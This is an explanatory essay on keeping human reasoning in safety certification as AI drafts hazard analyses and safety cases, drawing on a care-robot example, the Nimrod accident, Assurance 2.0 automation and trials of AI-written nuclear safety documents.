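# Keeping human reasoning in safety certification when AI does part of the work

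## What certification work consists of and how people drop out of it

Safety certification is the process by which a regulator or an independent body accepts that a system meets its safety requirements. Aircraft, many medical devices and nuclear reactors go through it, though for reactors it is called licensing. These systems are safety-critical, meaning their failure can injure or kill people. The work produces many documents, which engineers call artefacts, including hazard tables, test reports and a long written argument that the system is safe enough. For each artefact, somebody should have worked out how the system could hurt a person and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

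Text-generating AI can now draft many of these documents in minutes. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI in safety engineering, notes that some vendors and consultants advertise cuts of 60 to 80 percent in certification effort. But a hazard table can be produced without the reasoning it should record, and a signature on it doesn't show whether anyone did that reasoning.

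### A care robot, from first analysis to approval

Suppose a company builds a robot with two legs and two arms for elderly people who live alone. It fetches things, steadies its owner on the way to the bathroom and helps them get up from a chair. Siddique uses a similar robot as a running example.

The company first writes down what the robot is for, which already takes some judgement. The International Organization for Standardization's standard for personal care robots (ISO, 2014) does not apply to medical devices, so if the company offers the robot for rehabilitation after a stroke, it may need a different set of rules. The standard is also changing, and ISO's page for *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* shows a second edition in the approval phase.

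The team then carries out the hazard analysis, a structured search for ways the robot could cause harm. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, each entry lists who or what could be harmed, what conditions would trigger the harm, what signals would reveal it and how severe it could be. The team can start from existing lists of hazards. A draft of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has headings for batteries, loss of power, instability while carrying loads, collisions and autonomous decisions, and BSI, the British standards body, gives a similar list in a guide for consumers. Someone still has to work out what each heading means for this robot.

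On most machines, the emergency stop cuts the power and the machine comes to rest, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, perhaps onto the person it was helping. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that the usual machinery standards assume a machine without power is safe. That assumption fails for a walking robot, which is safe only while it keeps actively balancing. An engineer who copied "emergency stop cuts power" from a factory robot's hazard table would therefore be listing a hazard as a safeguard.

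The analysts also rate each hazard. According to *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), they consider at least how severe an injury would be, how long a person is exposed and whether the person could avoid the harm. These factors depend on the setting as much as on the machine. Siddique rates the same fault, an unexpected movement of the arm, as low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic whose patients have limited mobility, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not respond to a warning.

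Engineers have several established methods for the search:

- In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they take each component in turn and trace what follows if it fails.
- A fault tree runs the other way, from an unwanted event such as a dropped user down to the combinations of failures that could cause it.
- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "late" or "more" to each part of the design and considers what that deviation would lead to.
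- In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts treat the machine and the people around it as one system of control, and look for actions that would be unsafe at the wrong moment or in the wrong situation, even when no part has broken.

The choice of method affects what the team finds. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, analysed a two-armed robot that supports patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays. They used STPA together with SHARD, a relative of HAZOP for computer-based systems, and worked out the procedure with clinicians and patient representatives. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading what the robot was doing. FMEA and fault trees, which concentrate on failing components, suit such hazards less well. A few rows for the care robot, in the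 style of a SHARD table, might look like this:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect | Existing protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Robot withdraws its arms before the person has found their balance | Sensor reads a brief shift of weight as standing | Fall from a half-standing position | None |
| Omission | Robot does not respond to a call for help | Microphone misses a weak voice | Person tries to get up alone | Call button on the wrist |
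| Value | Robot pulls too hard | Settings left over from a heavier user | Bruising or a shoulder injury | Force limit in the arm |

The columns are easy to fill in, but Stefanakos and colleagues stress that the value of the analysis depends on analysts using the guide words imaginatively and then following up causes and consequences. Before the robot goes into use, no one can prove that the table is complete. Siddique notes that some failure modes come to light only through incidents, often years after the design is final. Experienced engineers who analyse the same system will also draw different fault trees, so there is no single correct answer to check a table against.

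The team derives safety requirements from the hazards, stating what the robot must or must not do. The first row might become "The robot shall keep its arms in place until the person has carried their own weight for a set time." Somebody has to choose that time and decide whether a requirement on the robot is the right remedy at all. The ISO draft sets a fixed order for dealing with each hazard, starting with safer design, then guards and other protective measures, then information for the user. A warning in the manual belongs to the last step and would do little for an owner with dementia. Stefanakos and colleagues likewise wrote requirements that make safety depend less on people acting at the right moment.

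Designers need to take the same care with figures from other standards. The ISO draft refers them to existing data on how fast parts of the body approach a machine, but a footnote requires them to consider whether the numbers fit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children".

The next step is testing, which on paper consists of a plan, a set of measurements and a verdict on each requirement. The part that requires thinking is judging whether the test resembles real use. Stefanakos and colleagues describe trials with a 50-kilogram mannequin full of force sensors, which helped establish how much weight the arms must bear. But a mannequin, unlike a person, does not get frightened and grab the nearest arm. If the care robot lifts the mannequin five hundred times without dropping it, the company knows that the robot can do the task, but *Physical AI* warns that success at the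 task does not by itself establish safety.

The company then assembles a safety case, also called an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robot is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes its usual form as a hierarchy of claims. The top claim is something like "the robot is acceptably safe in the home of a person living alone". Narrower claims support it, and test results, analyses and other concrete facts support those. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in a notation called GSN (Goal Structuring Notation).

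The hard part of a safety case is showing that the evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a reason why a claim or argument might be wrong, and GSN distinguishes two kinds. A rebuttal is a supported argument against the claim, for example that a trial user fell while the robot was helping. An undercutting defeater is a further fact that weakens the argument, for example that every lifting test used a mannequin. Someone has to think of possible defeaters before the robot reaches customers.

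Independent assessment is the last step. In the process Yu and colleagues describe, the developer prepares and reviews its own safety case, and the certification authority then accepts it if it finds no major flaw in the reasoning or weakness in the evidence. The assessor has to work out whether the argument holds, usually with less knowledge of the product than its makers have, and writes findings and a decision. Long safety cases make this harder. Yu and colleagues report that the case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers who must dig the argument out of so much material may end up checking the presentation instead of the argument, a weakness that predates AI drafting.

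People usually have to return to earlier steps. If the company fits a new gripper after the tests, for example, someone has to notice which hazards, requirements and claims depended on the old one.

### How much of the work a machine can take over

AI can enter this sequence at any point, and engineers use three phrases to describe the person's role when it does. With a human *in* the loop, a person must act or approve before an output takes effect. For example, an engineer accepts each new row before it enters the hazard table. With a human *on* the loop, the software updates the table by itself while an engineer watches and can reverse a change. With the human *out* of the loop, the software updates the table and nobody is in a position to stop it.

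These phrases describe where the person sits in the process, but little of what that person still thinks through. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a finer description by dividing work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting on the decision. Automation can take over each function to a different degree. In the care robot's hazard analysis, gathering might mean collecting incident reports and the relevant standards. Analysing means finding possible causes and rating them. Deciding means judging whether a risk is acceptable or needs another safeguard, and acting means issuing the table or changing the design.

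Two companies can both keep a human in the loop and still divide the work differently. In the first, software collects every relevant incident report and engineers do the rest. In the second, the software also proposes the hazards and their ratings, and an engineer approves them. An engineer makes the final decision at both companies, but at the second, the software has selected the hazards the engineer considers. Parasuraman and colleagues point out more generally that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. Human-factors researchers still dispute how well models like theirs predict what operators do in complex plants, but the models are better supported as a way to describe who does what.

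### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of what automation does to the remaining human work is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about operators in industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating trouble, and they can automate only what they know how to automate. Operators are left with the other tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought much about supporting.

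The operator of an automatic system typically still has to monitor it and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have lost them. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than the average operator has.

The same holds for knowledge. Bainbridge argues that people readily retrieve what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They don't retain classroom teaching without practice. She adds that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on their experience of running it by hand, which their successors will not have. An operator in control also keeps a current mental picture of the plant, made up of predictions and decisions already made. This picture takes time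 to build, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Bainbridge thinks monitoring may be the worse task, even though it looks easier. People do not closely watch something that has worked well for a long time. Managers may require a written log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no basis for judging its decisions beyond whether a result seems acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" and concludes that if someone must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to work by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient.

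The comparison with certification holds only in part, because a plant operator may have seconds to act, while a safety engineer can put a draft aside and return to it the next morning. But the argument about knowledge carries over well. An engineer learns how care robots fail by analysing them, and builds up a current picture of a particular robot by making its hazard table. An engineer who is given a finished table has to judge it without that preparation. Bainbridge's short paper does not settle how far such skills fade in practice, which would have to be measured.

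### Removal by design and drift

People can drop out of the reasoning in two different ways. The first is by design, when an organisation decides that a step will run without a person. That decision may be right. Bainbridge held that when a failure unfolds within a few seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, and that if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. No human supervisor could catch the care robot as it topples, so its balance has to be automatic. In the paperwork, a company might let software check on its own that every requirement has a test. The organisation can record such a decision and the reasons for it, and an assessor can object.

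The second way is drift into nominal oversight, which happens without anyone deciding on it. A person is still formally present, or signs, but no longer examines the matter independently. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes how this could happen in nuclear safety review, where a technical review may last months. Reviewers get used to an AI system that is usually right, and because the submissions are long and dense, they are tempted to accept a summary. Each reviewer may assume that a colleague has checked the output, and their ability to do the review by hand declines because they don't use it. A plainly bad tool would not cause this, since the institution would stop using it. Siddique expects managers to add to the pressure by allowing less time for the whole review once they see a preliminary analysis appear in minutes.

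Stein acknowledges that this is mostly anticipation, because regulators have so far made little large-scale use of AI in nuclear review. Slow review also has protections that a cockpit lacks: reviewers have time to think, several layers of people look at the same submission, and reviewers must justify their conclusions in writing. These protections work only while the people involved still reason for themselves. If a reviewer's written justification repeats what the AI produced, the file looks complete even though the reviewer has not checked the submission. Stein is therefore more concerned with whether anyone will catch an AI error than with whether the AI will make one.

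Psychologists have names for the habits behind this drift. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output in place of one's own search for information. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on a programme of experiments, distinguishes two errors that it can produce. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. Suppose the AI's draft for the care robot has no row for an owner who becomes confused and pulls against the robot's arms. The engineer checks every row that is there, finds them sound, and never thinks of the missing one. (The guide word "omission" in the hazard table is a different thing: there it is the robot that fails to act.)

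In an error of commission, a person follows the machine without checking it against other available information, or even when that information contradicts it. For example, the AI's draft might rate an unexpected arm movement as low risk, which would suit a factory. The engineer approves the rating despite having notes from a home visit that describe an owner with dementia who is alone most of the day.

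Automation complacency is the decline in checking that follows when a machine has usually been right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, combined it with automation bias, which researchers had typically treated separately, in one model based on attention. In their account, complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they do in most engineering offices. The care robot's engineer may have opened every test report cited in the first ten AI drafts and found nothing wrong. By the thirtieth draft, with two other projects due, the engineer opens only one or two reports. The thirty-first draft cites a lifting test of the old gripper, but the engineer doesn't open the report that would have shown this.

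## Deciding which reasoning must stay with people

Some certification work doesn't need to stay with people. If software can renumber the cross-references in a safety case, having an engineer spend a day on it makes nobody safer. But an engineer who spends a day working out why the care robot might let go of its owner too early learns something the company will need when the design changes. A timesheet records both as a day's work, so a company that wants to save time with AI needs another way to tell them apart.

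### Struggle that teaches and struggle that wastes time

In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, a talk on automating safety cases, Robin Bloomfield (2025) distinguished three situations. In the first, people produce a good safety case because the struggle is how they come to understand the system. In the second, they produce a good case despite the struggle, which is only inefficient. In the third, they struggle and still produce a poor case that leaves decision makers badly informed.

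All three could happen on the care robot project. Suppose the team spends an afternoon arguing about how the robot can tell that its owner is standing securely. At first they trust the weight sensor, but then they realise that a person can have both feet on the floor and still be hanging on to the robot's arm. The resulting requirement is one line long, but the team knows why it is there and what change to the robot would make it wrong. The same team then spends two days copying the requirement into four documents with different numbering, which teaches them nothing. Another team might spend months writing 400 pages without noticing that the lifting tests used the old gripper.

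Bloomfield proposes judging automation by its effect on both efficiency and understanding. Software that takes over copying is a clear gain. Software that replaces a team's afternoon of arguing over a requirement also saves time, and may produce the same wording, but then nobody on the team can say when the requirement stops being valid. When people struggle with a safety case and still write a bad one, that counts in favour of automation, because an AI draft should be compared with the safety cases people actually write.

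You can't reliably tell which kind of struggle a task involves by how dull it is. Bloomfield notes that editorial issues can lead to "Eureka moments". An engineer tidying the wording of the care robot's documents might find "user" in one place and "patient" in another, and discover that two groups had different people in mind.

### What a safety case is for

How much to automate also depends on what the company thinks a safety case is for, and Bloomfield argues that different views lead to different automation strategies. If a safety case is only something the regulator requires, the company should automate as much of its production as it can without losing quality. If it shows that people understand the hazards, they should do some of the work themselves, because they gain that understanding by making the case.

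The second view has a long history in Britain. Lord Cullen led the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. The Military Aviation Authority's guidance for British military aircraft, the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, quotes his description of a safety case as "the means by which the operator demonstrates to itself" that its activities are safe. This makes the operator the first reader of its own safety case, before the regulator.

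The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in the UK, includes a similar idea among the fundamental principles in its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). Principle FP.4 requires dutyholders, the organisations responsible for a site, to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards" through safety assessment. A complete file would not meet this principle if nobody at the site understood what was in it. But a guide for ONR inspectors records that the same principles define "safety case" as "the totality of the documentation" that a dutyholder develops to demonstrate safety. An organisation that reads only this definition could easily conclude that its job is to produce documents.

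A safety case report can exist without a safety case if nobody used the process of writing it to work out what makes the system safe or unsafe. The Military Aviation Authority, drawing on the safety researcher Tim Kelly, calls this perhaps the biggest trap in the field.

FP.4 does not specify which people must have the understanding it requires. A dutyholder is an organisation, so it could try to satisfy the principle by hiring consultants who understand the site and then leave. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, extends the principle to the people who take a decision, who must know enough about its risks to decide soundly and to answer for the result. He proposes that they write a document, called an Understanding Basis, explaining why their understanding is sufficient.

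Nobody needs to understand everything, and good design reduces how much people must understand. Bloomfield points to guards, simple devices that keep a system within safe limits whatever its more complicated parts do. If a separate limiter caps the force in the care robot's arm, the team doesn't have to follow every step of the software that moves the arm to argue that it won't crush anyone. They still have to understand the limiter and know which harms it doesn't prevent, such as the arm letting go too soon.

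### The Nimrod safety case

An accident shows what can happen when an organisation produces the document without the understanding behind it. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who led the independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and met a very hot air duct. Designers had created the danger in three steps, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

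The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot duct, number H73, was among them. BAE Systems nevertheless gave the impression at the handover meetings that it had finished the work. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later rated H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

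The Military Aviation Authority lists errors in the safety case that careful readers could have found. According to the safety case, a fire detection and suppression system protected the area where the fire broke out, but that area had neither. It was based on the assumption that the hot duct was in use only while the engines were starting, but crews used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning. It relied on insulation that had gaps and was missing in places. It also put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988.

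The people who flew and maintained the aircraft could have corrected several of these errors. But Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, that none of the operators at the Nimrod's home base had helped draw up the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Those who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway", so they saw their task as writing down something already known.

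Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Such judgements are easier to make after an accident, but this one is hard to dispute because H73 was already in the list and someone only had to follow it up. Besides the lack of thinking, Haddon-Cave blamed BAE Systems for deliberately not disclosing how much it had left open, and years of budget cuts and reorganisation for distracting the ministry from safety.

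The Nimrod safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, so a great deal of human labour does not prove that anyone has reasoned about the hazards. Haddon-Cave wrote that the ministry's team had "outsourced its thinking". It did so to a contractor, without any AI, so a company that bans AI from its safety work can fail in the same way. Software could catch some of the Nimrod errors. A simple count would have exposed the open hazards, and a comparison with maintenance records would have cast doubt on the leak rate. But noticing that the fire suppression system did not exist would have required someone who knew the aircraft, or at least an accurate description of it.

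Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable in 2017. He had recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, keep them short, give front-line crews and maintainers a major role, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

### How much of the paperwork is waste

Haddon-Cave also found that military safety cases in general were too long and repetitive, often because consultants wanted to justify their invoices. The safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and in some consulting firms secretaries wrote them. People would lose no understanding if they stopped doing such work.

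A more recent review reached similar conclusions about nuclear power. It came from a taskforce on nuclear regulation that the economist John Fingleton led at the British prime minister's request. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reported that the many approvals a project needs lead to excessive documentation and delay "without necessarily improving safety or environmental outcomes". It attributed the size and complexity of safety cases to confused roles, weak oversight and a limited grasp of how sites operate. At some defence sites, several layers of reviewers re-examine the same technical details.

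Fingleton's review does not measure how much of the paperwork is waste. His task was to speed up nuclear projects, and readers cannot check how common his examples are because he does not individually cite the consultation responses and workshops he drew on. But Haddon-Cave, who was investigating a fatal accident and was not asked to save money, made much the same complaints. Lord Cullen had made similar criticisms of railway safety cases after an earlier inquiry. Given this agreement, it is reasonable to believe that a substantial part of the paperwork does little for safety, though nobody can say how much.

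Fingleton also treats safety cases as more than a formality. He wants the organisations responsible for nuclear sites to write them for their own use, "to demonstrate they understand the assets for which they are responsible". His fifth recommendation is to shorten safety cases and return them to that purpose, and he wants the people closest to the hazards to lead the removal of redundant checks. The UK government has accepted all his recommendations in principle. According to S&P Global, the chief nuclear inspector, Mike Finnerty, has said that the fifth will require regulators and industry to change their mindset.

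Fingleton also favours AI as a tool for safety experts, but a company should decide what it can leave out before it automates the rest. When people write safety cases by hand, the effort of writing each page gives them a reason to keep the document short. AI removes most of that effort but doesn't reduce the work of a reviewer who has to understand the result. A company that automates a bloated process may therefore produce longer safety cases that get less attention per page.

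### The case for letting software build the argument

Even a short safety case contains repetitive work, and the strongest argument for handing it to software comes from Clarissa, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its engineers use Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. A case in this method can use theories as well as the usual claims, evidence and defeaters. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes theories as reusable templates for a piece of argument. In *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* (2024), Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues want them to replace arguments that engineers now construct ad hoc.

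A theory for the care robot might read: "A lifting function is acceptably safe if the team has identified its hazards, each hazard has a safeguard, and a test under representative conditions has shown that each safeguard works." Experts can examine this template once, and a regulator could approve it in advance.

To build a case, an engineer gives Clarissa's Synthesis Assistant the top-level claim, a description of the system's structure, the theories, the available evidence and any known defeaters, all of which must be in a formal logic language. The software uses the theories to split the top-level claim into narrower ones, attaches the evidence to them, and then produces a diagram and a written summary. Engineers still write a report around the result so that people can follow and judge it.

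If lifting involves 60 hazards, the software builds 60 branches of the same form. Instead of reading 60 slightly different wordings of one argument, a reviewer can concentrate on whether the theory is sound and whether it fits this robot. Bloomfield calls everything else "knitting". The software can also identify evidence that supports no claim and parts of the robot that no claim covers. It can generate every case that meets a constraint and pick the cheapest or the simplest. After a change of gripper, the company could run it again to see which branches no longer had evidence.

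This kind of automation is compatible with FP.4, because its purpose is to move human effort from the text to the reasoning behind it. Anyone who insists that engineers assemble all 60 branches by hand would have to explain what the engineers learn by repeating the task that many times. Bloomfield expects this burden to grow, to the point where engineers may have to justify not using AI, whereas now they have to justify using it.

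So far the benefits are mostly predictions. Bloomfield (2026) presents the simpler review as a hypothesis and gives no measurements of how long reviewers take or how many errors they find with and without the software.

### Five ways it could fail

Bloomfield looked for defeaters in the proposal, as he would in a safety case. He found five by brainstorming, so they are possible problems rather than failures anyone has counted.

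The first is unreliable output. Language models may produce argument structures that are plausible but wrong, and reviewers may find the errors hard to spot. A logic program does not invent arguments, but it depends on a correct translation of ordinary sentences into logic. Bloomfield tried this translation with Google's Gemini Pro on 285 claims from real safety cases. The model preserved the meaning of 249 claims and changed or lost part of it in the other 36. In one, it dropped "internal and external" from a phrase about abnormal conditions. Newer models would probably do better, and part of the problem was the format, a simple subject-verb-object statement that leaves little room for qualifications. But safety claims depend on qualifications. For example, shortening "safe for users who can stand unaided" to "safe for users" extends the claim to people who cannot stand unaided.

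Theories may also be scarce. If nobody has written theories for a field, the software has nothing to assemble and saves no time. This is an obstacle for a robot that lifts people at home, since there are few earlier cases to generalise from. It matters less to a company that plans ten similar robots and can spread the work of writing theories across them.

Where theories exist, they may be opaque, and validating one may take as much understanding as reviewing the whole case. The lifting theory looks simple, but the phrase "representative conditions" makes it easy to overlook whether a mannequin can stand in for a frightened person. A reviewer who accepts the phrase too quickly makes the same mistake in all 60 branches. If people had written the 60 arguments by hand, one of the writers might have raised the problem.

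The fourth danger is poorer discussion. Reviewers who receive a finished argument may challenge it less, and have fewer unexpected insights, than people who come to understand it by working through its structure. Bloomfield saw a similar risk when he asked two chatbots to suggest defeaters for a project. He noted the exercise could "displace actual thinking effort" and was "somewhat addictive".

Finally, people who rely on a generated argument may lose touch with operations. An argument can be consistent and still have little to do with how people use the system. The Nimrod safety case had this flaw even though it was written by hand. It counted a fire suppression system as protection, which would have made sense if the aircraft had had one in the right place. A program that checked only the logic would have found nothing wrong.

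Better models should reduce the errors, and investment should produce more and clearer theories. Poorer discussion and lost contact with operations are harder to fix, because they can occur even when every generated argument is correct. These two problems are a reason to plan how reviewers will use the time they save, for example by watching the care robot at work in somebody's home. But they are a weaker reason to return to assembling arguments by hand, since the Nimrod's safety case had both problems even though no software generated its arguments.

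### Sorting the care robot's tasks

A company can turn Bloomfield's distinction into a procedure by asking three questions about each task, in this order:

1. Does anyone use the result to make a decision or to operate the robot? If not, drop the task, after agreeing this with the assessor.
2. Do people who do the task learn something about how the robot could cause harm that they would not learn from reading the result? If so, people keep that part of the reasoning, even if software does the work around it.
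3. If the task teaches little, would a wrong result come to light without someone redoing the work? If so, automate it. If not, automate it only together with a separate check.

For six tasks on the care robot, the answers might be these:

| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the hazard table into a second report that nobody opens | Nobody | No decision depends on the copy, and it may fall out of step with the original |
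| Checking that every requirement has a test | Software | The answer is yes or no, and an engineer can confirm a sample in minutes |
| Assembling the safety case from agreed theories | Software, while people examine the theories and their fit | The sixtieth branch teaches nothing new, but a flaw in a theory affects every branch |
| Collecting incident reports about similar robots | Software searches and engineers read | People learn from how an accident happened, not from finding the file |
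| Working out how the robot could hurt someone during a lift | People, including carers and users | They need this knowledge to judge the requirements, the tests and every later change |
| Deciding whether the remaining risk of a fall is acceptable | People | Someone has to weigh the risk against the benefit and answer for the choice |

The search for incident reports needs a separate check, because nobody notices a report that the software missed. The team can test the search by checking whether it finds a few incidents they already know about. When checking requirements, software can confirm that a lifting test exists, but people have to judge whether a test with a mannequin is good enough, as part of judging the hazards of the lift.

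The last decision in the table should stay with people, even though software may estimate the probability of a fall better than they can. If it does, engineers should use its estimate, but the estimate doesn't determine how much risk of falling is worth accepting so that an 85-year-old can get out of a chair without waiting for a carer.

The second question is the hardest to answer honestly, because people tend to overrate what they learn from their own routine work. A manager can ask the last person who did the task whether anything they noticed led to a change in a hazard, a requirement or a test. The answer also depends on who does the work. Bloomfield recommends analysing automation role by role and asking who gains, who loses and how this changes over time. An engineer who has assembled twenty safety cases learns little from assembling another, but a new colleague may learn how claims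 depend on evidence. The company could let software assemble its safety cases and still have each new engineer build one by hand.

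## Finding out how good AI-written safety analysis is

Suppose the company building the care robot has decided which tasks to hand to software and now wants to know how good the drafts are. Published trials give plenty of figures on speed, because drafting time is easy to measure, but fewer on quality. To judge a hazard analysis, the company would need to know which hazards it left out, and few trials have tried to count the missing hazards.

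### Trials in nuclear licensing

In March, the US Department of Energy (2026) announced a trial in which Everstar's Gordian software turned a preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor into part of a licence application. The application had to suit the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors in the United States. Gordian generated 208 pages in one day, and the department says a team of people typically needs four to six weeks for this task.

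Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that an expert reviewed the document, chapter 5 of an application, and found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. The software still had trouble telling a safety limit from an operating range. A plant should normally run within its operating range and must not pass a safety limit, so a reader who confuses the two could badly misjudge the margin between them.

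The expert checked the chapter for accuracy, missing information, consistency and grammar, but neither account gives the number of errors or missed hazards. A count would have revealed little about how well AI can analyse safety, because experts had already written the safety analyses and Gordian was moving their findings into another format. A department spokesperson attributed the gaps in the chapter to incomplete source documents. That is a fair defence of the tool, but it also means that a hazard the original analysts overlooked would probably be missing from the new chapter too.

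The comparison of one day with several weeks also leaves out some human work. Experts wrote detailed instructions for each step before Gordian started, and an expert read the result. Neither account gives the time these tasks took.

Idaho National Laboratory, a partner in that trial, has published two more detailed evaluations. In the first, *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft tool to write one chapter about a test facility for small reactors. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Nuclear safety analysts who read the chapter found that it described a boric acid control system and an emergency core cooling system that aren't in the design. The chapter also gave a power of 600 megawatts, although the facility takes reactors of up to 20 megawatts. Parts of the AI agents' conversation with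 each other also appeared in the text.

The analysts nevertheless estimated that the draft would save about half the time needed to write the document by hand. They based this on reading the draft, and nobody timed two teams doing the same job. The chapter also mostly described the plant, which is very different from searching for new hazards.

Some of the errors came from the old model, GPT-4o. Sinha Roy and colleagues gave the same prompt for one section to two newer chatbots and scored the results out of five on four criteria. The Microsoft tool averaged 2.5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, scored 5 on all four. The design documents limited the leak rate of the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second. Both newer models gave this figure, but the Microsoft tool gave 10,500. One section is a small sample, but it is enough to show that GPT-4o's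 mistakes are poor evidence about current models.

The evaluation also showed how much a draft can depend on settings that its readers never see. Before writing, the tool searches the project's documents for relevant passages, and a user can choose how closely a passage must match. With a loose setting, the draft included features that were plausible for nuclear plants in general, such as a secondary control centre, but had no clear basis in the documents. With the strictest setting, it omitted details such as the wind and snow loads on the buildings.

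The laboratory had planned a tougher test. In a plan with the same title, Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2025) proposed to compare the AI's document section by section with the safety analysis the department had already approved for this facility. Experts who had not worked on the approved version would make the comparison, and department staff would then do a mock review. But the case study used a new document format, which had no public examples and was structured quite differently from the approved analysis. The analysts therefore had no reference document, and nobody counted what the AI had missed that people had included.

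The laboratory's second evaluation, *From Data to Evidence* by Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, came closer to counting omissions. It deals with the safety report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University. For every topic the regulator's guidance requires, software searches the reactor's own documents for relevant passages, and a language model writes the section from those passages and cites them. If the passages do not cover a topic, the model must insert a marker for the missing information.

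The software drafted the report's 53 sections in about 90 minutes and left 201 such markers. Mandelli and colleagues consider the markers a benefit, because a human author might write around a gap so fluently that nobody would notice it. The draft also contained serious errors. One section described the reactor's low-enriched fuel as highly enriched uranium, because the search had returned general guidance for other reactors. The team adjusted its instructions, redrafted nine sections, and then counted no remaining unsupported claims.

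All 201 markers refer to topics on a list that people wrote beforehand. If the care robot's company used similar software, the software would add a marker when there was no evidence under the heading "instability while carrying loads". It wouldn't add one for an owner who becomes confused and pulls against the robot's arms unless somebody had already thought of that and added a heading.

The software also flags sentences that don't closely resemble any source passage. This catches some invented claims, but a sentence can resemble its source and still be wrong. "The robot keeps its arms in place until the person is upright" is very close to "until the person has found their balance", but someone who is upright may not be balanced yet and could fall if the robot moved its arms away.

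### Tests of hazard analysis

Researchers have also asked language models to look for hazards themselves, mostly with STPA or HAZOP. The early tests used models that are now outdated, but the design of those tests is still instructive.

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) used an early version of ChatGPT to analyse a water heater. They described the heater in simple sentences and asked 78 questions built from STPA's guide words, such as whether opening a valve too early could make the water dangerously hot. They each marked every word of the answers as useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. Of the 78 answers, 64 percent contained something useful and 59 percent contained something incorrect, so at least 23 percent contained both.

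One answer, for example, was right that opening the inflow valve early would not overheat the water, but it also contained the false claim that the inflow doesn't affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank. Water flowing in can cool the tank. An engineer who only wanted a yes or no would have got the right answer but also a false idea of how the heater works.

As the heater got more complicated, the share of incorrect words in the answers rose from about a tenth for the simplest version to more than a third for the most complex. Even the most complex version, with a few valves and a heat exchanger, was far simpler than a walking robot.

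Diemert and Weber also told ChatGPT that there were no dangerous events besides those they had listed. In trial runs without this sentence, it had raised others, such as the water in the tank freezing. The restriction was sensible because they wanted answers they could score, but it meant they tested how well the model answered an analyst's questions, not whether it could point to a danger the analyst had not considered.

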